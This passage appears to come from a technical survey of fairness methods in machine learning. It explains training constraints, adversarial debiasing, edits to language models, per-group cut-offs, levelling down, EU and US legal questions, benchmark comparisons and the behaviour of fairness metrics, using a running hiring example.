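A decision tree grows by adding the question that tells it most about the outcome, a quantity called information gain. In 2010 Faisal Kamiran, Toon Calders and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed subtracting what the question reveals about the protected attribute:

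score = information gain about hiring − information gain about sex

Suppose half of the women in the hiring example have taken a career break, none of the men have, and the firm hired nobody with a break. An ordinary tree would split on the break first, because it gives 0.153 bits of information about hiring and a degree gives 0.147. But the break also gives 0.311 bits about sex, and the degree only 0.029. Subtracting the information about sex from the information about hiring gives scores of −0.158 for the break and 0.118 for the degree, so the new tree splits on the degree first. Zafar (2019), in *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that the method can also change the decision at the end of a branch, which affects all the men and women who reach it.

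Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues (2011) added a penalty to logistic regression. It is the mutual information between the decision ŷ and the protected attribute S:

loss + η × Σ P(ŷ, S) log [P(ŷ, S) / (P(ŷ) P(S))]

Here η is the penalty weight, and the sum covers every combination of decision and group. The mutual information is 0.035 bits for the firm that hired 20% of the women and 40% of the men. It would be the same if the two rates were swapped, and zero if they were equal. According to Zafar, the method requires each applicant's protected attribute at decision time.

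Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted a model that could do without it. They also wanted to control the impact ratio, but this changes only when somebody crosses the boundary between acceptance and rejection. An algorithm that improves a model in small steps therefore often cannot tell which way to move. They replaced the ratio with the covariance between group membership z and each person's distance d from the boundary, which is positive for people the model accepts:

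minimise loss, subject to |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ| ≤ c

This substitute can fail. In an example from Zafar, five women are one unit below the boundary and a sixth is five units above it, so the women's average distance is zero. Half the men are on each side, and their average distance is also zero. The covariance is therefore zero, but the model accepts 50% of the men and 17% of the women.

Even when the constraint works, it can make a model much less accurate. In a simulation with 4,000 people, an ordinary model was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A strict constraint brought the acceptance rates to 50% and 51% but cut accuracy to 74%. When group membership was more closely related to the outcome, equalising the rates cut accuracy to 60%.

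The objective also does not specify whose decisions should change to make the groups more equal. On data about which bank customers took out a fixed-term deposit, the constraint narrowed the gap between age groups only by rejecting people in the favoured group whom the ordinary model had accepted. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer a version that cannot reject chosen people whom the ordinary model accepted. In the simulation with the closer relationship, protecting the favoured group in this way led the model to accept 98% of one group and everyone in the other, with an accuracy of 53%.

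Another version reverses the problem by minimising the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by no more than a set percentage. This is close to the American guidelines, under which an employer should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two serve its purposes about equally well.

### Turning the constraint into weights

Each of these methods works only with certain kinds of model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to use any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records. For statistical parity, their program works as follows:

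1. It starts with equal prices on a gap in men's favour and a gap in women's favour, so the two cancel out.
2. It uses the prices to work out what accepting or rejecting each person would cost, and turns the difference between the two costs into a weight for that record.
3. It trains an ordinary model on the weighted records.
4. It measures the model's acceptance rates and raises the price on any gap that is over the limit.
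5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until neither a different model nor different prices would improve the average result by more than a small amount.

With the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier calculation, accepting a man adds 0.2 of a mistake to the total and accepting a woman subtracts 0.2. The weights are therefore 1.2 for hired women and rejected men, and 0.8 for rejected women and hired men. Reweighing shifts the weights in the same direction but computes them once from the records, while Agarwal and colleagues' program keeps adjusting its weights according to the trained model's decisions.

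The program returns all the models it has trained and picks one at random for each new applicant. This gives better trade-offs than any single model can, but two identical applicants may get different answers. A firm that finds this unacceptable can try a range of penalties and keep the best single model. But with four groups, it would have to search over three penalties for statistical parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

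The method can enforce statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not predictive parity, because precision depends on whom the model accepts. It does not need the protected attribute at decision time. Its guarantee for new applicants is weaker when their group is small. The margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group with 100 people in the training data has a margin about ten times as large as one with 10,000. In tests on four datasets, the method usually removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it from yes-or-no decisions to tasks with more than two outcomes.

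### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary tries to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Training improves the adversary's guesses and adjusts the predictor to be accurate while making those guesses worse. In simplified form, the predictor minimises

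prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

If the adversary does no better than chance, the output carries no information about sex that this adversary can use, which is the aim of statistical parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the output must only avoid adding to what that outcome already reveals about sex. This adversary is given the prediction itself, whereas Madras and colleagues' adversary was given a new description of the data. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that Zhang and colleagues' method substantially reduced bias in predicting income.

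### When the model cannot see the attribute

Most of these methods allow Žliobaitė's compromise, in which the algorithm uses sex during training but the finished model does not. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this is worse than openly using separate cut-offs.

They first show that it cannot be more accurate. For any given pair of acceptance rates, the most accurate rule accepts the people in each group with the highest probabilities of a positive outcome. A model without access to sex may match this rule's accuracy but cannot exceed it.

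Their other objection is that such a model can raise women's acceptance rate only by favouring attributes that are more common among women. If these attributes reveal everyone's sex, the model can reproduce the separate cut-offs exactly, and hiding the sex column only creates the appearance of equal treatment. If they reveal sex only partly, the model favours people whose attributes are typical of women, whether or not they are women.

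Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated applicants. Past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and five for women. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average for women. An ordinary model was 96% accurate, with an impact ratio of 0.26. Adding Zafar and colleagues' constraint made the model favor long hair, which raised the ratio to 1.05, and accuracy fell to 74%. The constrained model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the firm would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

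No sensible employer would consider hair length when hiring, so the researchers also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so they simulated past prejudice by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other columns predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, five of the 43 people who lost their places under the constraint were women.

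The constraint raised the impact ratio from 0.714 to at most 0.776. Separate cut-offs raised it to 0.783 at the same accuracy, and to about 1.0 with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On four of five public datasets, separate cut-offs gave a higher impact ratio than the constraint at equal accuracy. On the fifth, both methods gave a ratio of about 1.

Five women is a small number, but more ordinary columns than hair length can cause the same problem. In the firm's files, a constrained model could learn to reward career breaks, which would help men who had taken one but not women who hadn't. The version that protects chosen people from rejection only partly solves this, because it covers people in the training data but not later applicants.

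Zafar replied in 2019 that the accuracy argument depends on knowing the true probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues had shown in 2017 that, with limited data, cut-offs chosen after training can be worse than a constraint applied during it. When Zafar gave the constrained model access to sex at decision time, the gap between the two approaches nearly disappeared. On the American census data, the constrained model was 83.9% accurate with a mean difference of 0.09, compared with 84.0% and 0.07 for separate cut-offs.

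The other, practical part of the reply is that a firm may not know an applicant's race, or the law may forbid using it. Zafar cites the legal scholar Mark MacCarthy, who reads recent US Supreme Court decisions as more tolerant of changes based on neutral variables, even ones that correlate with race. Zafar adds that the law is unsettled, including on whether an algorithm may use race only during training.

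Wilms and Heitz make that legal distinction harder to defend. They examined a method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente for finding good trade-offs between accuracy and disparity, using a model that does not take sex as an input. They trained it on the American census data, sorted people by their estimated probability of a high income, and calculated the share of each sex that the model accepted at each level. When they chose a solution with a mean difference of 0.05, the model had in effect lowered the cut-off for one sex and raised it for the other, though neither cut-off was sharp. They tested only one model on one dataset, and they call the evidence anecdotal. But if separate cut-offs are direct discrimination, it is not obvious why a model that approximates them through proxies should be legal.

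### Removing disparities inside language models

A language model learns associations between names, pronouns and jobs from text, not from a table with a column for sex, so researchers must change its training or its internal calculations.

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences how to score answers. If those preferences are skewed, the chat model can learn the same bias. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train the reward model under statistical parity, equalised odds or a counterfactual constraint. They prove that fairness in the reward model carries over to the chat model when a penalty keeps the chat model close to its original behaviour. In tests on several models, bias fell significantly and answer quality stayed the same or improved. *FairLLaVA* (2026) applies an idea like Kamishima's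 to models that process both images and text, penalising the mutual information between demographic attributes and the model's internal representations.

For decisions based on ordinary records, language models may offer little advantage. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional methods, including adversarial training, with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini with descriptions of people. The six tasks concerned income, reoffending and credit. The traditional methods scored 48% to 60% better on average on the fairness measures, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Stronger language models did not reverse the result. Training a language model on all the records helped, but did not make it significantly fairer than the traditional methods in any comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute earlier, more favourable results largely to test sets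 with equal numbers from each group and outcome, a balance that is rare among real applicants.

A researcher can also edit a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text. If activations for male and female names differ mainly along one direction, the researcher can give every text the same value along it. Suppose male names average 3 along this direction and female names average 1. Setting every text's value to 2 removes the difference and may disturb the model less than setting them all to 0, a value the model might never normally produce.

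Karvonen and Marks used this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), after their realistic hiring prompts had produced differences of up to 12% between groups. They found the directions for race and sex with simple artificial examples, then applied the edit to the hiring task. Instructions not to discriminate had failed, but with the edit the differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models kept most of their ability. However, their test, like other paired tests, misses proxies, so a model that passes could still mark down every applicant with a career break.

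Other edits change the model permanently. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) compares several of them with further training, and the results for one model show why a bias score is not enough:

| | Gender-bias score | Correct answers on a common-sense test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.02 | 77.8% |
| Interpretable neuron editing | 0.84 | 77.3% |
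| Further training | 0.81 | 76.1% |
| Two other edits | 0.08 and 0.14 | 50.5% and 50.7% |

The last two edits almost eliminated the measured bias, but the edited models did little better than guessing on the test, which has two options per question. Neuron editing left the model's ability almost intact but removed less than a fifth of the bias. On a second bias measure, the model scored 58.9 both before and after neuron editing.

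An edit aimed at one kind of bias can also worsen another, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). One of the methods it examines, BiasEdit, trains small networks to adjust a few of the model's parameters so that a stereotyped sentence and its opposite become equally likely, while predictions about neutral sentences stay the same. Each edit uses examples of only one kind of bias, such as gender or religion, so this training does not prevent other kinds from growing.

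## Adjusting a trained model's decisions, and how the removal methods compare

A firm that buys a screening model may be unable to change its training data or procedure, but it can still change some of the model's decisions through post-processing. To choose which ones, the firm needs a sample of past cases with the model's output, each person's group and, for most fairness criteria, the true outcome.

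The simplest method sets a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the firm interviews everyone above 60. For statistical parity, the firm ranks women and men separately and interviews the same share of each list, which might mean women above 52 and men above 66. For equal opportunity, the firm looks only at past applicants who proved qualified, and sets the cut-offs so that the same share of qualified women and qualified men pass. A penalty during training also leads to separate cut-offs in the ideal case, but with this method the firm chooses them directly and can change them without retraining the model.

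Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran and colleagues introduced in 2012, changes only the decisions that the model is least sure about. The firm chooses a band around the cut-off, accepts the women inside it and rejects the men. If the model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the effect is the same as a cut-off of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. A wider band changes more decisions. Like massaging, the method targets borderline cases because changing them should reduce accuracy the least.

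### Equalising the odds with yes/no decisions

Equalised odds is harder to reach because two rates have to match at once. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the most accurate way to reach it after training. The method works even if the firm has only the model's yes/no decisions. In that case, the firm cannot distinguish between people of the same sex who received the same decision, so it can only choose among them at random. It sets four probabilities of getting a job, one each for women the model accepts, women it rejects, men it accepts and men it rejects.

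The problem can be shown on a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. In the hiring example, the women are at (0.07, 0.50) and the men at (0.10, 0.70). Rejecting everyone in a group would put it at (0, 0), accepting everyone would put it at (1, 1), and reversing every decision would put the women at (0.93, 0.50). By mixing these options and its current decisions at random, the firm can move the women to any point inside the four-sided figure with these corners. The men have a similar figure. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie inside both figures. Finding the point with the fewest errors is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

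For both sexes, the firm hires qualified people at seven times the rate of unqualified people (0.50 / 0.0714 for women and 0.70 / 0.10 for men). The two groups' points are therefore on the same line from (0, 0), with the women's point closer to (0, 0). If the firm keeps each hired man with probability 5/7 and otherwise rejects him, the men's rates fall to 0.50 and 0.07, the same as the women's. This is the most accurate solution. On average, the firm rejects about 11 men it would have hired, ten of them qualified. The men's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.71, and the firm hires no additional women.

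The program rejects men at random rather than raising the women's rates because it cannot identify the qualified women among those the firm rejected. Only 15 of these 80 women are qualified. To raise the women's true-positive rate to 0.70, the firm would have to hire 40% of the 80 at random, which would add six qualified women and 26 unqualified ones. Equal opportunity, which does not constrain false positives, leads to the same result as equalised odds here, because hiring those 32 women would add a net 20 errors, while rejecting men at random adds fewer than nine.

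A firm could tell the program that missing a qualified applicant is worse than hiring an unqualified one. In this example, the solution stays the same until missing a qualified applicant counts about 2.8 times as much as hiring an unqualified one, and then the best solution is to hire everybody. Yes/no decisions contain too little information for a sensible compromise.

### What scores add

If the firm has the model's scores, it can choose whom to add or drop. Suppose six of the eight highest-scoring women it rejected are qualified. Lowering the women's cut-off to hire these eight gives the women the same rates as the men, and nobody loses a job.

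| | Women hired | Men hired | Women's true- and false-positive rates | Men's true- and false-positive rates | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm as it is | 20 | 40 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Equalised odds from yes/no decisions | 20 | 28.6 on average | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Raising women's true-positive rate at random | 52 | 40 | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70 |
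| Equalised odds from scores | 28 | 40 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.82 |

Accuracy improves in the last row only because the firm had been holding women to too high a standard and had turned away a group in which three-quarters were qualified. If a model already makes as few errors as possible, most people just below its cut-off are unqualified, so hiring more of them lowers accuracy.

To find the best solution in general, the analyst draws a curve for each group that shows its two rates at every cut-off. Equal opportunity requires only the same height on both curves, so one fixed cut-off per group is enough. Equalised odds requires the same point, and the curves may meet only at the useless ends, where the firm accepts everyone or no one. The firm must then use chance to bring the better-predicted group below its own curve. It sets two cut-offs for that group, say 50 and 70. It accepts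 every man who scores above 70 and rejects every man who scores below 50. It accepts those in between with a set probability, so two men with identical files can get different answers.

Hardt and colleagues tried the methods on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They imagined a lender who makes money on any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared the profit under different rules with the highest possible profit.

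| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white people, but equalised odds required the lender to classify every group as poorly as the one for which the scores were least accurate. The lender also lent more cautiously, so reliable borrowers in all four groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

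### Levelling down

Philosophers call this kind of result levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) discusses cases where a method makes the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The men who lose their jobs at random are a pure example. No woman gains, and a firm that needs 60 people now has 11 vacancies.

They trace the problem to the measures. A measure that records only the gap between two groups improves by the same amount whether the worse-off group rises or the better-off group falls. A method that closes the gap while preserving as much accuracy as possible will do whichever loses less accuracy. This is easy to see in post-processing, but training under a constraint can have the same effect. One bank's constrained model, for example, narrowed an age gap only by rejecting people it would otherwise have accepted.

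The objection is strongest in medicine. If a screening program finds cancer more often in one group than in another, it could equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the first group, which would make nobody healthier. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can stigmatise the people it is supposed to help and weaken solidarity between groups. They accept that equality might sometimes justify levelling down, but say that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to show that it does.

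Hardt and colleagues, writing before this criticism, offer a partial defence. The rule limits a lender to the accuracy its scores achieve for the worst-predicted group, which gives it a reason to collect better information about that group. Without the rule, collecting that information may not be worth the expense if the group is small. The burden of uncertainty moves from the group to the lender, which can reduce the uncertainty by improving its predictions. But the ten qualified men still bear some of the burden, and they have no way to improve the model. The defence also works only if the lender does improve its predictions, and Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a trained model only when better data and attributes are no longer an option.

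Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital could require the program to find at least 90% of cancers in each group. This prevents levelling down, because finding fewer cancers in the group where the program does well would not help meet the minimum. In the hiring example, a minimum true-positive rate of 0.70 would protect the men's jobs, but it would not help the firm identify qualified women. With only yes/no decisions, the firm would meet the minimum by hiring 32 women at random, as in the third row of the table, and its accuracy for women would fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

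### Are separate cut-offs legal?

Separate cut-offs treat a man and a woman with the same score differently because of their sex, which looks like direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues compare them to quotas, which the EU's Court of Justice allows only within narrow limits. In *Marschall*, the court accepted a policy that preferred women among equally qualified candidates, because the employer assessed each candidate individually and could still choose a man based on his particular circumstances. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that let a sufficiently qualified woman be chosen over a better-qualified man. If the scores measure merit, a lower cut-off for women has much the same effect.

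Reject-option classification comes closer to what the court allows. An employer could treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified, and prefer the underrepresented group among them. Weerts and colleagues think this might pass as a tie-breaker, provided somebody reviews each case and can overrule the preference. A fully automatic version probably would not pass. Courts may also find it hard to say whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 reflect equal qualifications, because a precise score doesn't show how uncertain the model is.

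They reply, as they do for biased records, that correcting a biased score prevents discrimination, and they extend this argument to models that are simply less accurate for women. They add that the objection applies to more than visible cut-offs, because when base rates differ, any method that enforces statistical parity or equalised odds must treat some people with the same risk differently.

Sometimes a model's results can't show whether an adjustment corrects a bias or gives a preference. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary lenders. The first combines applicants' financial records with something that reveals their race, such as the language they speak at home. The second uses only income, which directly affects whether people can repay but differs between racial groups. The researchers chose the numbers so that the scores, groups and repayments have identical statistics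 in both cases, which means that equalising the odds requires the same adjustment. This adjustment removes racial profiling by the first lender but is closer to affirmative action for the second. A court that cares about the difference needs to know how the scores were produced.

American law bans adjusting employment test results by race or sex, and Weerts and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based college admissions may affect affirmative action more widely. But employers can also be challenged over unequal results, and one question in such a disparate-impact case is whether the employer could have met its goals with less inequality. Wilms and Heitz say their calculation of the best possible trade-offs could help to answer it, because it needs only an estimate of how the chances of success are distributed within each group. A plaintiff might use it to show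 that an employer's model is worse than it had to be. However, the best alternatives would usually have a separate cut-off for each group, which the employer may not be allowed to use.

### When adjusting afterwards is enough

Even where the law allows it, post-processing can work only with the information that remains in the model's output. Hardt and colleagues prove that this is enough if the scores are good. Call the best possible scores, the true probabilities, R*, and the model's scores R. Let d be the largest difference between the shares of people that R and R* put above the same cut-off, within any combination of group and true outcome. For a suitably scaled cost of errors, adjusting R after training then gives

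cost ≤ lowest possible cost under equalised odds + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01, adjusting the model gives a loss at most 0.028 higher than the best possible method would, so a firm with nearly perfect scores would gain almost nothing from a fairer training procedure.

Adjusting a model's decisions can greatly reduce accuracy when the adjustment has poor information to work with. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be put in terms of hiring. Half of all applicants are qualified. Sex matches qualification 95% of the time, so nearly all the qualified applicants are men, and a test matches it 90% of the time. When the two disagree, sex is the better guide, so the most accurate yes/no rule hires every man and no woman. Its decisions depend only on sex, so the only way to adjust them to equalise the odds is to give every applicant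 the same chance of being hired, whatever their ability, which is right half the time. A rule that used only the test would have been 90% accurate and met equalised odds exactly.

*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, a random adjustment can always reach equalised odds and still do better than guessing. The result does not cover a rule that depends on sex alone, which is an unusual case.

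Using scores would also solve the problem in the example, because a man who passed the test would score higher than a man who failed it. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second version in which scores don't help. If the designer limits how many attributes the model may use, as firms often do to keep models simple or because they have few records, training may drop the test altogether. They conclude that designers must deal with discrimination during training, and propose using fresh data afterwards to correct what is left. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real models resemble their example.

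### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023) address this question in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hundreds of papers since 2016 had reported improvements on the post-processing method, but Cruz and Hardt suspected that two errors had made many of the comparisons unfair.

Suppose a paper reports that its new training method is 80% accurate and leaves a gap of 0.05 between groups' error rates, while an older model adjusted after training is 78% accurate with no gap. The new method's advantage may come entirely from the gap it was allowed to keep. Popular software packages offered only strict post-processing, which makes the error rates exactly equal, whereas most other methods equalize them only approximately. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version that allows any chosen gap. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need to decide some cases at random.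 In one of their examples, the best solution with a gap of 0.05 used a fixed cut-off for each group.

The other error is to start from different models. If the new method is built on a better learning algorithm, it may win for that reason alone. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which is roughly post-processing in reverse. They take a model that someone has trained to be fair and choose the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, with no limit on the gap. This shows how good its underlying scores are. They can then compare it with other unconstrained models, or adjust it to any gap they like. (Differences in how many people each model accepts can distort comparisons too.)

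They tested 20 methods. Four were ordinary learning algorithms, and the other 16 combined these with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, including Zemel and colleagues' fair representations and Agarwal and colleagues' reweighting procedure. Five of the six datasets came from a US census survey and concerned income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house. Each covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The sixth, on the use of medical services, covered about 49,000. The protected attribute was race. They trained every method with 50 different settings on each dataset, which gave 1,000 models per dataset, and repeated the census tests with two racial groups instead of four, for a total of 11,000 models.

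For each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They adjusted it to every gap from zero upwards in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on new data. In all 11 tests, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error, so the problem Woodworth and colleagues identified did not appear in any of them.

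Cruz and Hardt summarise their advice as taking the best unconstrained model and choosing cut-offs for each group, but their results support a slightly different version. On three of the five census datasets in the main tests, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. Those methods evidently produced better scores, perhaps partly because some of them use far more computing time. One of these most accurate models used a method that takes between ten and a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model. A firm looking for the most accurate model should therefore not rule out fairness methods, even if it plans to set the final cut-offs separately.

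The finding also rests on a limited range of tests. Cruz and Hardt used only tables, for which standard algorithms probably come close to the best possible scores, and not images or text. The census datasets are also much larger than most employers' files, and the results were least certain on the medical dataset, which was the smallest. Some of the tests were easy, because with only two racial groups, the most accurate models on two of the datasets had a gap below 0.01 before anyone adjusted them.

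The study covers only equal error rates, so it does not show which method is best for statistical parity or predictive parity. It also assumes that the decision-maker is allowed to look up a person's race and apply a different cut-off for each race. A firm that cannot do this has to choose among the other methods.

### Other benchmarks

*Through the Data Management Lens*, an earlier comparison of 18 variants of 13 methods on three datasets, was less favourable to post-processing. The post-processing methods were generally the fastest, coped best with errors in the training data, and worked about equally well with different types of model, while pre-processing results varied noticeably across models. But the researchers thought post-processing was too simple to give much control over the balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's version with an adjustable gap answers much of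 that objection, at least for equalised odds.

In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the predictive parity of nearly 400 combinations of methods and models on ten datasets. Most of them worked at LinkedIn, and they wanted to know how much a company could achieve without using group data. They found predictive parity difficult to reach without group data. Methods that used the data only during training gave significant improvements, which helps firms that cannot use it when making decisions. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. An ordinary model built from decision trees was often both more accurate and fairer than neural networks with added fairness methods. Researchers who test a new method on only one type of model could easily miss this.

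The test data can mislead as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues compared language models with older methods, including equalised-odds post-processing and reject-option classification. The language models' fairness results improved by between 36% and 138% when the test set was balanced, with equal numbers of people from each group and outcome. The hiring example shows how this can happen. A perfect model accepts 30% of the women and 50% of the men, a mean difference of 0.20. If the tester picks women and men so that half of each are qualified, the same model accepts 50% of both and the difference disappears, although its decisions about real applicants have not changed.

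Training a language model on all the records is a more genuine improvement. The trained model predicted significantly better than the older methods in 37.5% of comparisons, though it was never significantly fairer.

### What software projects use

Judging by public code, developers seem to choose post-processing least often. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 GitHub projects that used one of 13 fairness libraries. Most were tutorials or exercises, but 60 had real applications, such as credit approval and predicting disease. Of the removal methods these projects used, 44.8% were in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing. Pre-processing was more popular at first, but in-processing later overtook it.

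Three of the libraries, including the widely used AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, offer equalised-odds post-processing, so availability doesn't explain the difference. Post-processing should also be more convenient than in-processing, which may need different work for every model. Hsu and colleagues note that a company can add post-processing to an existing model without understanding how the model works, test the two versions side by side, and explain a change of cut-off to lawyers and managers. But post-processing usually requires each person's group at the moment of decision, and companies often lack this information or restrict who may see it.

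Many developers may not know which method to choose. Das and colleagues found that developers often asked for advice on this in the libraries' discussion pages and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own case. The tools can also fall out of date. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 open-source fairness tools for *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* and found that only 32% were still maintained. Half of the tools offered both detection and removal, with removal mostly during training. These counts cover only public code, and a bank or an employer that sets separate cut-offs has little reason to disclose it.

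## How discrimination measures behave

The mean difference depends on how many applicants a firm accepts as well as how it treats them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the firm ranks every man above every woman. With 20 jobs to fill, it hires 20 men and no women, and the mean difference is 0.20. With 100 jobs, it hires only the men, and the difference is 1. With 180 jobs, it hires all the men and 80 of the women, and the difference falls back to 0.20. The impact ratio is then 0.80, so the firm meets the four-fifths rule even though it ranked every woman below every man. With 200 jobs, it hires everybody, and no comparison of acceptance rates can reveal how it ranked them.

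### Allowing for the acceptance rate

*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) demonstrated the problem on the Adult dataset, a set of American census records in which the favourable outcome is a high income. Žliobaitė trained an ordinary model and moved its cut-off step by step from accepting everyone to accepting no one. The mean difference between men and women shrank towards zero at both ends, although the model's scores stayed the same.

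The normalised difference corrects for this by dividing the mean difference by the largest value it could take at the same acceptance rate. Let π be the share of all applicants whom the firm accepts, and α the share of applicants who belong to the favoured group. The difference is largest when the firm accepts everyone in the favoured group before anyone in the protected group. If the places run out first, the favoured group's acceptance rate is π/α and the protected group's is 0, so the difference is π/α. If there are places left over, the favoured group's rate is 1 and the protected group's is (π − α)/(1 − α), which makes the difference (1 − π)/(1 − α). The smaller of these two expressions is always the right one:

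maximum difference = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α))

In the hiring example, π is 0.30 and α is 0.50, so the maximum is min(0.60, 1.40) = 0.60. The normalised difference is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. For the firm that ranks every man first, the normalised difference is 1 whether there are 20, 100 or 180 jobs.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Žliobaitė trained three kinds of model on the Adult data, first with the sex column removed, then with the labels massaged as well. One of them was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each attribute as separate evidence. All figures are percentages.

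| | Acceptance rate | Mean difference | Normalised difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 24.7 | 19.9 | 54.4 | |
| Logistic regression without sex | 20.1 | 17.6 | 59.6 | 84.9 |
| Logistic regression after massaging | 22.1 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 83.5 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 14.4 | 10.9 | 51.3 | 81.4 |
| Naive Bayes after massaging | 15.4 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 81.5 |
| Decision tree without sex | 19.6 | 17.9 | 61.8 | 85.0 |
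| Decision tree after massaging | 22.9 | 6.1 | 18.1 | 83.5 |

Logistic regression without sex as an input has a mean difference of 17.6 points, slightly better than the 19.9 in the records. But it also accepts fewer people, and its normalised difference is higher, at 59.6 against 54.4. Massaging lowers the normalised difference to 21.3, so its improvement is real. Naive Bayes without sex has a much lower mean difference than logistic regression, mostly because it accepts only 14.4% of people.

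Accuracy has a similar flaw. Since only 24.7% of the people in the data have high incomes, a model that rejects everyone is 75.3% accurate. Žliobaitė therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which compares a model's accuracy A with the accuracy R of random decisions at the same acceptance rate:

κ = (A − R) / (1 − R)

Logistic regression without sex has a kappa of 0.57 and naive Bayes without sex has 0.42, a much larger difference than the one between their accuracies of 84.9% and 81.4%. The loss from fairness also looks larger when measured by kappa. For the firm that makes no hiring errors, closing the gap while keeping 80 hires lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.90 and kappa from 1 to 0.79.

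The normalised difference is unreliable at the extremes, where it was meant to help. If a firm accepts 199 of its 200 applicants and the one it rejects is a woman, the mean difference is 0.01. The maximum is also 0.01, so the normalised difference is 1, the worst possible score. If the rejected applicant is a man, the score is −1. The scale is also lopsided when the groups differ in size, and the score can fall below −1, which Žliobaitė's survey gives as the limit for discrimination against the favoured group. If 80% of applicants are men and the firm hires all the women and no men, the mean difference is −1 and the maximum is 0.25, so the formula gives −4. To correct this, an analyst would have to use the other group's maximum whenever the difference is negative.

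The raw mean difference also translates directly into a number of people, unlike the normalised difference. A mean difference of 0.01 means that for every 100 women, one fewer gets a place than would at the men's rate. Someone deciding how many people to compensate needs that number. The normalised difference is better for comparing two rankings.

Measures for other kinds of program have the same problem with their ranges. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their studies of recommender systems, programs that suggest things such as jobs or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 fairness metrics for these systems. Some fail because they divide by zero, and others cannot reach the ends of their intended scale. On a scale from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair), a score of 0.5 is poor if systems can only score between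 0.3 and 0.6, even though it looks moderate. Some metrics stay close to 0 however unfair the system is. Like Žliobaitė, the researchers corrected several metrics by rescaling them to the range that a system can reach.

### Differences and ratios

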